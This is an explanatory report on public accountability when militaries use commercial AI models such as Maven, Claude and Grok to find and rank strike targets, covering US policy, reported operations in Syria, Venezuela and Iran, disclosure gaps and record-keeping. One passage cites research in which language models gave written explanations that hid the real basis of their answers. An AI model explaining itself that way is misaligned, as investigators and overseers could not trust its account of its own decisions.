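# Public Accountability for State Use of Commercial AI in Lethal Operations

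## How commercial AI enters a lethal operation and who must answer for it

Armed forces and intelligence agencies buy AI models from private companies and use them to find, rank and assess the targets they strike. Several of those companies sell much the same models to the public. When a model helped choose the people killed in a strike, people outside the unit that fired may want to know what the model contributed, whether anyone checked it, and who answers if it was wrong. States have procedures for asking such questions about soldiers, spies and weapons makers, but most of these are older than commercial AI and worked unevenly even before it arrived.

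Most of the public evidence comes from the United States. The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) started Project Maven in 2017 to have software watch drone video. Analysts then typically spent sixteen-hour days on the footage, as the Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026), told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record*. Despite an uproar among its employees, Google supplied early algorithms until its contract ended in 2019, according to Lawfare. Palantir, a data-analytics company, built a prototype display for the results, which grew into the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI-enabled targeting platform. Every US regional command had it by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text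 to summarise, answer questions and draft, came later. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the military term for the steps from looking for a target to checking the damage. These steps are roughly the same whether planners take days over a fixed site such as a radar station (deliberate targeting) or minutes over a truck that has just left a tunnel (dynamic targeting).

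The first step is finding possible targets. Maven draws on satellites, data brokers, social media and the military's own drones and sensors, according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York. A computer-vision model trained on labelled pictures marks anything in the imagery that resembles a vehicle, building or person, so that analysts know where to look. A language model can translate intercepted calls and search thousands of reports for every mention of an address. Analysts may never see material that neither model flags.

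Identifying a potential target means establishing what it is and whether the law allows an attack on it. A vision model may correctly classify a vehicle as a truck without showing whether it carries rockets or bread. Suppose a building once housed a militia's headquarters and now houses a clinic. The vision model counts the people and cars going in and out, and the language model condenses forty old reports into one paragraph that describes the building as a headquarters. The paragraph reads as well as a correct one would, so a reader may not notice the error without asking for the dates of the reports.

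An analyst then nominates the building for a target list, in an entry that gives its coordinates, its function and a reason for striking it. Other staff vet the entry. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concede in bold type in their 230-page manual on these procedures that carelessness can cause strategic harm to the United States and its allies, as Aftergood (2016) reported in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*. A language model can draft the entry and rank it against the others. Rank matters because aircraft are few and commanders tend to work from the top of the list. In the 2026 air campaign against Iran, US forces reportedly used Maven with Anthropic's Claude inside it to identify priority targets and help select munitions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026).

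Specialists next match a bomb, a fuze and an aim point to the building, and estimate how many civilians the blast will reach. Much of this work uses ordinary physics software. A vision model can count people and a language model can suggest a weapon, but the earlier mistake about what the building is carries over into the civilian estimate, because a clinic at midday holds different people than a headquarters does.

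In a legal review, a military lawyer advises on whether the target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive for the military gain. Stanley testified that AI agents on the Pentagon's general-purpose platform, GenAI.mil, already give personnel real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict. He presented them as a replacement for static manuals and did not mention reviews of particular strikes. Even without these agents, a lawyer who relies on a model's summary of the building will apply the law to the wrong facts if that summary is wrong.

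A commander or an officer with delegated authority approves the strike. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) opens with a line that US Admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." No public evidence contradicts him. However, the location, description, ranking and casualty estimate that the approving officer sees may all have passed through a model.

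During the strike, a vision model may steer a munition in its last seconds. Analysts then assess the damage by comparing images from before and after. A vision model can pick out the changes and a language model can write up the result, which for the imaginary clinic might read "headquarters destroyed". If the assessors rely on the same description that led to the strike, their report will reinforce the error.

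Commercial AI appeals to militaries because it speeds up targeting and requires fewer staff. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recount that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. According to Stanley, the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East fell from weeks to hours. Smaller staffs also leave fewer people who could later remember why a target was on the list.

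### Decision support, autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

Everything in that walk-through up to the approval is decision support, meaning that software finds, ranks or assesses, and a person decides whether to strike. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. Ramos (2026), a former Ranger platoon leader, bases *We Shot the Wrong People* on this distinction. In Afghanistan in 2009 he authorised fire on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI that fused the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he would still not let AI decide whether to fire in close ground combat.

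The main US policy on the subject, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012 and deals with weapons. Its latest version cited here, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023), sorts them into classes. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention by an operator, and it still counts as autonomous if an operator can watch and override it. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Systems in every class must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...".

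According to the Congressional Research Service, that phrase requires a person to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate on its own. Many people wrongly take it to mean that a human must approve each shot, which is why Horowitz (2025) subtitled *Autonomous Weapon Systems* "No Human-in-the-Loop Required". Allies use different wording, with Britain asking for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO for "clear human responsibility", according to The Cove, an Australian Army site.

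The directive's main control is senior review. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a similar trio must approve it again before fielding. They check, among other things, testing, the legal review, and whether the design accounts for risks to non-targets. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are certain operator-supervised defensive systems that fire at objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive defines an "unintended engagement" as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. It has design and testing rules to make such events rarer, but no procedure for investigating one or telling the public.

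Decision-support software mostly falls outside the directive, which does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems", to unguided bombs, or to munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as laser-guided ones. If a language model puts the clinic on a list and a pilot drops a laser-guided bomb on it, neither the model nor the bomb needs the directive's review. The boundary is unclear, though. A semi-autonomous weapon may itself cue targets to an operator and prioritize them, as Maven does from a server. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as weapons plus the related equipment they need, and a lawyer could stretch that definition to cover targeting software. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, proposes resolving the question by treating the software chain as a weapon system in its own right.

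The directive is also under revision. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June 2026 to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. The House Armed Services Committee wants to extend it to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Congressional Research Service found that, as of April 2026, Congress had passed no law on the department's use of AI models or their reliability. One of the directive's five ethical principles reaches a little beyond weapons, stating that personnel remain "responsible for the development, deployment, and use of AI capabilities". It makes clear who is responsible, but not to whom they must answer.

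### From the vendor to the approving officer

Several organisations handle a model before its output reaches the officer who approves a strike. The vendor trains it and decides what it will refuse to do. A cloud company hosts it on servers cleared for secret data. Claude entered US classified networks in 2024 through a partnership between Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon's cloud business. The integrator, which for Maven is Palantir, connects the model to the military's data, writes its instructions and designs the screen that displays its output. A programme office buys and maintains the whole system. The Army is to manage all Maven contracts, according to a March 2026 Pentagon memo reported by Bloomberg (2026). The regional command then loads its own data and sets its own priorities, and its analysts, lawyers and commanders use the output.

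A bill in the U.S. Congress would cover contracts for "development, training, fine-tuning, evaluation, hosting, integration, or provision" of AI for the Pentagon, and a different firm could hold the contract for each. The clinic could get onto the list because the vendor's model dropped a caveat from a report, because the integrator's search tool left out the dates, because the command never refreshed its database, or because an analyst had ninety seconds for each entry. An outsider could not tell these causes apart. Each party also sees only its own part of the process, and the vendor may see the least, depending on its contract.

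The companies involved can also change. According to Lawfare, another company maintained the same algorithms after Google left Maven, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended the work. A 2021 inquiry into a 2019 strike might have had to trace one set of algorithms through three firms. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over the limits the company placed on its use, and the Pentagon allowed up to six months to replace it. An investigator who arrives after such a switch cannot re-run the old model and compare the results unless someone has kept the model and a log of what it produced.

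The Pentagon promises in its memo that making Maven a permanent programme will create "clear lines of accountability for performance". This is a supplier's accountability to its buyer. It will help if the software is slow or inaccurate by the buyer's measure, but it makes no one accountable to people outside the purchase.

### What accountability means

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability in 2007 as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An official who reads out a statement and leaves the room has perhaps been open, but has not been held to account, because nobody could ask further questions or impose a penalty.

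Ramos describes a small but complete case of accountability. As soon as he heard that his platoon had engaged the wrong location, he told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. The actor was known, and the forum was his commander, who was on the radio and had the power to discipline him. If a model had contributed to the decision, the officer could still say it was his, but he might be unable to explain the part that came from the software. Bovens's first requirement of an actor is to explain his conduct.

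Superiors have the most power to question and punish those responsible, but they often ordered the operation or share the blame for it. Congress can summon officials and cut off money, though it depends on what the executive sends it. Inspectors general, who audit and investigate agencies from within, can read secret files, but they mostly recommend actions that others must take. Courts can punish and award compensation, but American judges usually decline to review a strike. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by the relatives of two Yemeni men whom a drone had killed in 2012, holding that judges could not review the decision to strike. The public can vote and protest based on what it learns, but getting that information may take litigation. The Intercept obtained the records behind *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) only by suing for them.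 The victims' families have the strongest claim to an answer, but they are the least able to get one because most are foreigners.

In NSPM-11, President Trump made accountability one of four pillars of national security AI policy. That pillar makes commanders and agency heads answerable for censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the privacy of American citizens, but does not mention people killed in strikes.

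### Legal responsibility and the gap for unintended deaths

International law holds a state responsible for violations of the laws of war by its armed forces, regardless of which company wrote the software they used. Commanders are criminally responsible for unlawful orders, and for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Anyone who commits a war crime or knowingly helps commit one can be tried, including, in principle, a company's employee, but no legal system holds the AI model itself responsible.

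War crimes require a guilty mind. Bombing a clinic is a crime if the attacker knew what it was, and some international judges have accepted recklessness as enough. An honest and reasonable mistake is not a crime, and if the staff also took feasible precautions, the state has broken no rule and owes no compensation. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, argued in *AI and the Actual IHL Accountability Gap* (2022) that this is the gap that should worry people. (IHL is international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict.) She points out that often no one was legally responsible for unintended civilian deaths even before AI, though much of the debate assumes that machines have displaced a responsible human. Her proposed remedy, war torts, would make states pay for civilian harm without proof of a crime.

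The accountability gap predates commercial AI. In July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, a cruiser with the computerised Aegis air-defence system, mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Relatives sued the United States and companies that had helped build Aegis, but in 1992 a federal appeals court threw out both sets of claims because the deaths arose from combat. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting liability, and no court ever ruled on whether the ship, the state or the manufacturers were at fault. A vendor whose model misdescribes a building today could expect to rely on the 1992 ruling.

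Human Rights Watch would narrow the gap by classifying more of these deaths as violations. The group argues that an army that fields a system before testing can show how it behaves cannot foresee its effects, and so cannot meet its duty to take precautions. It also argues that an army may not choose a method that leaves only seconds for checking and then use the lack of time as an excuse. The second argument seems to me the stronger, since the army itself created the time pressure. Militaries can answer that "feasible" has always depended on the circumstances at the time, and that a faster system may also free staff to check more. Which side is right about a given strike depends on what error rate the testers had measured, what the screen showed, and how long the officer looked. Crootof's point holds either way, because some strikes will kill the wrong people after everyone has done what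 the law asks.

### Armed conflict, covert action and killing outside armed conflict

Who learns of a death depends heavily on how the operation is legally classified. In an armed conflict, the laws of war allow soldiers to kill enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them, and the government usually acknowledges the operation. In the United States, the president reports to Congress on sending forces into hostilities, and the Pentagon must report to Congress each year on civilian casualties.

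A covert action is an operation abroad in which the government intends to hide its role. US law requires the president to approve it in a written finding and to inform the congressional intelligence committees, or in exceptional cases only a few congressional leaders. The public is not supposed to learn of it. If a model were used in a covert killing, its part would also be secret, and the vendor's staff might not know that the operation took place.

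Outside armed conflict, human rights law is much stricter. A state may kill only when that is strictly necessary to protect life, and it must investigate the death promptly and independently. The United States disputes that its main human rights treaty binds it abroad. Governments also have some freedom to choose whether to call a situation an armed conflict. The Trump administration has described its strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs, which began in September 2025, as part of an armed conflict with cartels. Many specialists in the law of war reject that description.

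Shared software makes it harder to label an operation as military or intelligence. US lawyers call military operations "Title 10" and intelligence activities "Title 50", after the parts of the US Code that govern them, and the oversight committees are divided the same way. Stanley told Congress that two Pentagon AI projects are breaking down the barriers between Title 10 and Title 50 data, and NSPM-11 orders the military and the intelligence agencies to set up joint exchanges of data and models. A model might then flag a man based on an intelligence agency's intercepts, and a military command might strike him. Each set of committees could reasonably assume that the other had received the report.

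## Known cases and how they became public

Reporters and officials have tied commercial AI to three American operations in which people died: the 2019 raid on the leader of the Islamic State, the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026, and the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. There are probably others. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) lists Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine among the places where forces have used Maven, but does not link it to particular strikes there.

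### The Baghdadi raid, 2019

In October 2019 American special forces raided north-western Syria to capture or kill Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the head of the Islamic State, who blew himself up when cornered. The public did not learn that AI had played a part until March 2026, when the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson published *Project Maven*, a history of the US military's AI programme of that name. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), Manson revealed that US forces used the Maven Smart System in the operation. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, mentions a second use, in the drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020.

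Maven's contribution in Syria is much less clear. The software might have found the house, or it might only have drawn boxes around people on a drone feed. Kraus (2026), *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, another review of the book, gives some dates that support the second possibility. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps only began testing whether Maven Smart System could directly help with targeting in 2020. Maven's first algorithms had gone to Somalia in late 2017, where special operators found them useless and disconnected them. Later versions were still wrong in more than half their detections, although during a live raid one spotted a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. It is only a guess that Maven may have done something similar for the Baghdadi raid.

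The Pentagon has made this history hard to obtain by exempting Maven from freedom-of-information requests since soon after the Google controversy of 2018 and by classifying the programme's budget. Manson relied on hundreds of interviews. Kraus wonders whether some interviewees gave a curated view, which is a reasonable concern because people who built Maven would like to be associated with the Baghdadi raid. Just Security cites no official confirmation.

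Manson also describes a use with a far larger death toll, though Americans did not fire the weapons. From 2022 the XVIII Airborne Corps passed Ukraine the locations of Russian targets that it had found with Maven's help. It sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest day. Officers called the targets "points of interest" to avoid implying that the United States was fighting Russia.

### The capture of Maduro, January 2026

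American forces bombed sites in Caracas and seized President Nicolás Maduro. No Americans died, but Cuba and Venezuela said dozens of their soldiers and security personnel did. About six weeks later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the military had used Claude in the operation. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026), the military used the model through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, and AI-enabled targeting helped with the bombing.

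Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) is more cautious. Two sources told Axios that forces used Claude during the operation as well as in the preparations. Axios could not establish what the model did or whether the Palantir partnership was involved, and noted only that the military had earlier used Claude to analyse satellite imagery and intelligence. Claude was then the only model from the big companies available on classified systems, which makes the basic claim easier to believe, but the bombing detail needs more support.

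The Pentagon declined to comment to the *Journal*, and Anthropic said it could not discuss any operation. A senior official told Axios anonymously that Anthropic had asked whether the raid used its software, and cited this as a reason to reconsider the contract. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later repeated the complaint on the record. *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Points Out Contradiction in Pentagon's Decision*, from the Office of Senator Mark Kelly, includes a hearing transcript in which Michael says the company had "questioned the Maduro raid and whether their software was used inappropriately". Michael never said the military used the software, though his remark makes little sense unless it did.

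### Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran hours after President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Within days, the *Journal* reported that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, was using Claude anyway. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, quotes the newspaper's list of tasks: "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". CBS News confirmed the use through two sources of its own in *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*. The Brennan Center compiled the fullest account from press reports, according to which AI recommended hundreds of targets, located and ranked them, and assessed whether striking them was legal. Claude did not necessarily do all of that work, because Maven also contains other models.

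Officials confirmed the use in stages. Michael told CBS News that the department used Claude for jobs such as synthesising documents and improving logistics. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in a video that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data in seconds, but he named no product. On 17 March Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported Stanley as saying that the Pentagon would need more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran operations. A week later, at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, Senator Jack Reed asked whether the military was using Claude in Iran. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, declined to give details but said that "the use of the system is active right now".

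Nobody in government has confirmed that Claude identified targets, and one official came close to denying it. At the hearing where he complained about the Maduro raid, Michael said Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude to target an adversary's military infrastructure. He seemed to add, in a garbled sentence, that the department was avoiding such uses. If so, the *Journal* was wrong on the point that matters most for accountability. Both accounts could be partly true. Analysts might draw up the target list themselves but have Claude summarize the reports they base it on. That would be enough to cause the mistake in the example of the clinic that was once a militia's headquarters.

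Michael also said that the Pentagon had frozen the model's code and blocked Anthropic's updates when it declared the company a supply-chain risk. If forces used the same version from then on, an investigator would at least know which one to examine.

### The Grok declaration

The most specific official statement about a commercial model in combat came from a lawsuit over air pollution. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over 27 gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power its data centres, alleging that the company never obtained the permits it needed. On 15 June the U.S. Department of Justice filed *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), asking the court to let the government join the case and to dismiss the suit.

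Its lawyers attached a sworn declaration by Stanley on the importance of xAI's model, Grok, to national security. They wrote that Grok, working through Maven, had enabled US forces in Iran to deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". Stanley called this proof of the "greatly increased operational efficiency" brought by the Grok Gov Model, a version for government users. C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026), named after the US campaign, reports that Stanley listed targeting among the missions Grok supports inside Maven, along with intelligence, readiness and recruitment. He did not explain how operators used it.

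The declaration is better evidence than an anonymous leak, because an official who lies under oath commits a crime, but it supports a weaker claim than the headlines made. Middle East Eye's *US used Musk's Grok AI to deploy 2,000 munitions during Iran war* (2026) reports that Stanley credited the 2,000 strikes to "MSS workflows", the processes of the Maven Smart System. The Justice Department's lawyers attributed them to Grok. A Maven workflow may combine vision models, databases, maps and more than one language model, so a strike that went through Maven did not necessarily involve Grok in any important step.

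The dates are also unclear. C4ISRNET places the 96 hours in the first four days of the war, while Middle East Eye says that Stanley gave no dates. If C4ISRNET is right, the Pentagon must have begun using Grok for classified targeting within about two weeks of Axios reporting that only Claude was available for it. Stanley himself said in March that the Pentagon was also relying on Claude in the same operations. The two models may have run side by side, the 96 hours may have fallen later, or Stanley may have credited xAI with work that Maven did with Claude's help.

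Stanley had a strong reason to stress Grok's importance, since the declaration to the court was meant to keep xAI's power on. The government did not invite anyone to test the claim, and its position was that the court need not examine Stanley's account of the strikes. The Justice Department argued that its reasons for wanting the case closed "do not dictate whether this Court should dismiss", because the judge has no say in the matter.

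### What the target counts show

Much of the case that AI transformed the Iran campaign rests on the campaign's pace. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven. Just Security gives the same number, but for targets the US reportedly selected rather than struck. Stanley told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a related data platform had "enabled U.S. forces to strike upwards of 13,000 targets", but he named no commercial model in that testimony. Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian casualties, puts the combined US and Israeli total at 17,000 targets in 40 days, or about 425 a day. That figure covers two armed forces with different software, and CBS News could not establish whether Israel was using Claude.

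These numbers count targets, not what AI did, and a target can be a missile base that planners put on a list years before the war. Commanders use up such lists on the opening day of an air campaign, and how many targets they can hit depends on aircraft and munitions as well as on analysis. On the heaviest early day of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, long before Maven, the US-led coalition flew about 1,700 sorties, including some 500 cruise missiles. Sorties are not targets, so this does not refute the tenfold claim, but it shows that a very large first day is possible without AI. The Pentagon has not published how many previously unlisted targets the software proposed or how many of its proposals people rejected, and one would want both numbers before crediting the software.

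The counts don't measure accuracy either. In tests that Just Security describes, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and Maven's rate fell to 30% in snow. Those results concern computer vision and may be out of date. A faster system with that error rate would produce more wrong targets per hour unless people caught them.

The pace of targeting limits how much checking can have happened during the war itself. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If twenty teams shared them equally and worked around the clock, each team would have had about 29 minutes per target. That might be plenty for a radar station that analysts had vetted for months, but far too little for a building that a model had flagged that morning. An officer Manson interviewed described rapidly agreeing with Maven's detections: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Nobody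 outside the military knows how the time was divided in Iran.

### What Congress knew during the war

In early March, NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* reported on what members of the House Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Pentagon, knew about the use of AI in the strikes. Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, said that Congress did not know enough about it and promised to press for classified briefings. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman, said that he did not know whether a person was always involved in approving strikes. "I don't have that kind of fidelity into it," he said, adding that his plate was full and that he was not looking for such detail. Rob Wittman, another Republican on the committee, was confident that a human always makes the decision. Wittman may have been right, but neither he nor Rogers had a required report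 on the subject to rely on.

On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats, led by Sara Jacobs, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. According to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026), they asked what role AI played in selecting targets, assessing intelligence and making legal determinations, and whether and when a human reviewed its output. They also asked whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the girls' school in Minab that an American strike had apparently hit and, if so, whether a human had verified "the accuracy of this target". Senators led by Chris Van Hollen had written to Hegseth about the school and other civilian casualties the day before, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

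The lawmakers were asking these basic questions almost two weeks into the war. They may have learned more in private. The Senate hearing where Davies confirmed the use of Claude continued behind closed doors, and Senator Mike Rounds, who chaired it, wanted a further classified session on Anthropic. Committee members cannot tell voters what they learn in secret briefings.

The same hearing showed that a legal duty to inform Congress is little guarantee that Congress will be informed. The law under which the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk requires the department to notify the defence committees and summarise its reasons. Reed said that the committee had received no such notice, although the department had already given its risk analysis to a court in California. Davies believed that the department had complied. Rounds checked with the staff and sided with Reed. That duty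 was clearly worded and named its recipients, but it concerned a purchasing decision, and no equivalent duty covered the use of a model in a strike.

### Leaks, a book and a lawsuit

| Operation | Reported AI role | Route of disclosure | Official confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raid on Baghdadi, Syria, October 2019 | Use of Maven Smart System; exact task unclear | Manson's book, March 2026 | None known |
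| Capture of Maduro, Venezuela, January 2026 | Use of Claude during the raid; the *Journal* also reported AI-enabled targeting | Unnamed sources to the *Journal* and Axios, February 2026 | None; one official's complaint implied it |
| Iran war, from 28 February 2026: Claude | Intelligence assessment, target identification and battle simulation inside Maven | Unnamed sources to the *Journal*, CBS News and others | Use confirmed in March 2026; role in targeting unconfirmed |
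| Iran war: Grok | Part in Maven work behind strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours | Sworn declaration in the xAI pollution case, June 2026 | Yes, but without an account of what Grok did |

None of these disclosures resulted from a reporting requirement. Journalists found people willing to talk, or the government spoke for its own purposes. Cooper's video praised the speed of American forces when the press was already reporting on their software. Stanley gave the figure of 13,000 targets in testimony asking Congress to support more investment, and the figure of 2,000 appeared in a motion to protect a supplier. Jon Bateman, who hosts a Carnegie Endowment podcast, told listeners "The government won't tell you" to explain why he had turned to Manson for the basic facts about AI in war.

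Learning about cases this way distorts the picture. Claude dominates the record partly because its maker and the Pentagon were in a dispute, which gave people on both sides a reason to talk. Grok's maker had no such dispute, and Grok appears in the record only because of a matter involving gas turbines. Axios could not tell whether the military had used other models in Venezuela, and a company on good terms with its customer could stay out of the news indefinitely. In Israel, too, the public learned how the military was using Microsoft's services only through press investigations.

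Officials also volunteer successes more readily than errors. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, a member of the Maven team wrote on LinkedIn that the civilians would have lived if the Pentagon had put Maven's AI on drone feeds sooner. Kraus notes that Maven had no part in that strike. No official has yet publicly named a strike that went wrong because of an AI model. There may have been none, but because disclosure is voluntary, the lack of reports is weak evidence of that.

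The Pentagon's best argument for silence is that an enemy who knows which tools are searching for him can learn to hide from them. This is a serious reason to conceal methods, such as which signals a model uses or how it can be deceived, but a much weaker reason to conceal that a model was used at all. In June, in the same year as the strikes, Stanley named the product, the platform, the number of targets and the length of time in a public court filing meant to help a company keep its turbines running.

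## Which AI uses count and what must be recorded

A duty to report or investigate needs a fact that triggers it and a record made at the time. The public still does not know what logs Maven keeps or for how long.

### Whether duties should follow deaths or tools

Under a simple rule, a death would trigger every duty, whether or not the military used AI. The Pentagon's civilian-harm instruction of December 2023 already works this way, requiring commands to assess reports of civilian deaths whether or not their staff used software to find the target. Such a rule has a lot in its favor, because victims' families have the same claim to an answer either way, and a human approved the strike. Some of the worst errors also involved no AI. In 2015 an American gunship crew mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for another building and destroyed it, killing 42 people. The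 strike on the school in Minab may prove to be a similar case. According to Just Security, commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before that strike, and nobody has publicly attributed it to an AI error.

A rule that singles out AI also gives units a reason to hide their use of it. If only text written by a model requires extra paperwork, an analyst can avoid the paperwork by retyping the model's text and presenting it as their own.

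Supporters of separate duties for AI argue that it is hard to see why a model produced a given output. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise who check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how AI reaches a decision. Investigators indeed cannot read reasons out of a model's billions of numerical settings, and asking the model for them does not help much. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed two models worked examples in which the correct answer was always A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions, and their written explanations did not mention the pattern. But investigators can experiment on a model in a way they never could on a person. They can give it the same forty reports about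 the clinic again, this time with the dates attached, and see whether the word "headquarters" disappears. They need the original model and inputs to do this, so the opacity of AI is mainly an argument for better records.

Software faults also repeat. A tired analyst makes mistakes on one shift, while a search tool that strips the dates from reports does it to every command on the system. If a fault like that spoiled one entry in a hundred, a campaign of 13,000 targets (the number Stanley gave for Iran) would contain 130 bad entries with the same cause. If the records showed which version of the tool processed each entry, whoever found the first bad one could look for the other 129, as a carmaker recalls every car with the same brake part. Under a rule based only on deaths, each of the 130 would be a separate accident, and many would never come up because nobody on the ground managed to report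 them.

### How far reviewers defer to the machine

The remaining argument for treating AI differently is that the people who check its output may defer to it. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over other evidence. In a 1999 study, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually reliable. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it noticed 97%. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though other gauges showed it was wrong.

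Students in a simulator work under very different conditions from a targeting cell, but there is also evidence from war. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, after the system had classified the aircraft as missiles. A Defense Science Board task force later found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that crews had been trained to trust the software. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that reviewers often spent about twenty seconds on each person in Gaza whom a system called Lavender had marked as a militant, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

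Military users do not always defer to AI. Special operators in Somalia, for example, disconnected Maven's first algorithms. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how well 9,000 adults in nine countries could tell friendly from hostile aircraft. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew more. This suggests that training helps, though the participants were members of the public and had no commander waiting for their decision.

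A command could measure its staff's deference to an AI model if it recorded the number of targets the model proposed, the number the staff rejected and an accurate error rate from testing. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 targets and tests have shown that it is right 60% of the time, as Maven once was with tanks. A team that accepts 990 of them must have let through at least 390 wrong ones, which shows that it was not checking.

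### Three places to draw the line

Much of the dispute over whether deaths or the use of AI tools should trigger accountability duties goes away if different duties have different triggers. An investigation can wait until somebody reports a death, but staff have to make a record before anyone knows that the strike went wrong. The duty to keep records therefore has to depend on the use of AI. Lawmakers could require a record for any use, for a material contribution, or only for output that no person reviewed. A material contribution means output that shaped the choice of target, the timing or weapon, or the estimate of civilian harm.

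| What the model does | Any use | Material contribution | Unreviewed output only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling in a target entry | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| Translates the intercepted call on which the entry rests, and no linguist checks it | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Flags a building that two analysts then confirm from the images | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
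| Drafts an entry that an officer accepts in twenty seconds | Counts | Counts | Does not count, on paper |
| Fails to flag an ambulance in the yard | Counts | Counts, but the file shows no sign of it | Does not count |

Unreviewed output is the weakest trigger for counting an AI use. Officials insist that a human always decides, so by their account almost no strike would qualify. The rule would also reward token review, since an officer could keep a use from counting just by clicking "accept." It would, however, concentrate effort on the riskiest practice and give commanders a reason to have a person review the output.

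A standard that counts any use of AI is easy to apply because nobody has to make a judgement. It would be useless as a trigger for reports to Congress or the public, since every regional command has Maven and nearly every strike would qualify. Officials could then hide an important case among many trivial ones, such as spelling corrections. But using the standard to trigger an automatic log would add little work.

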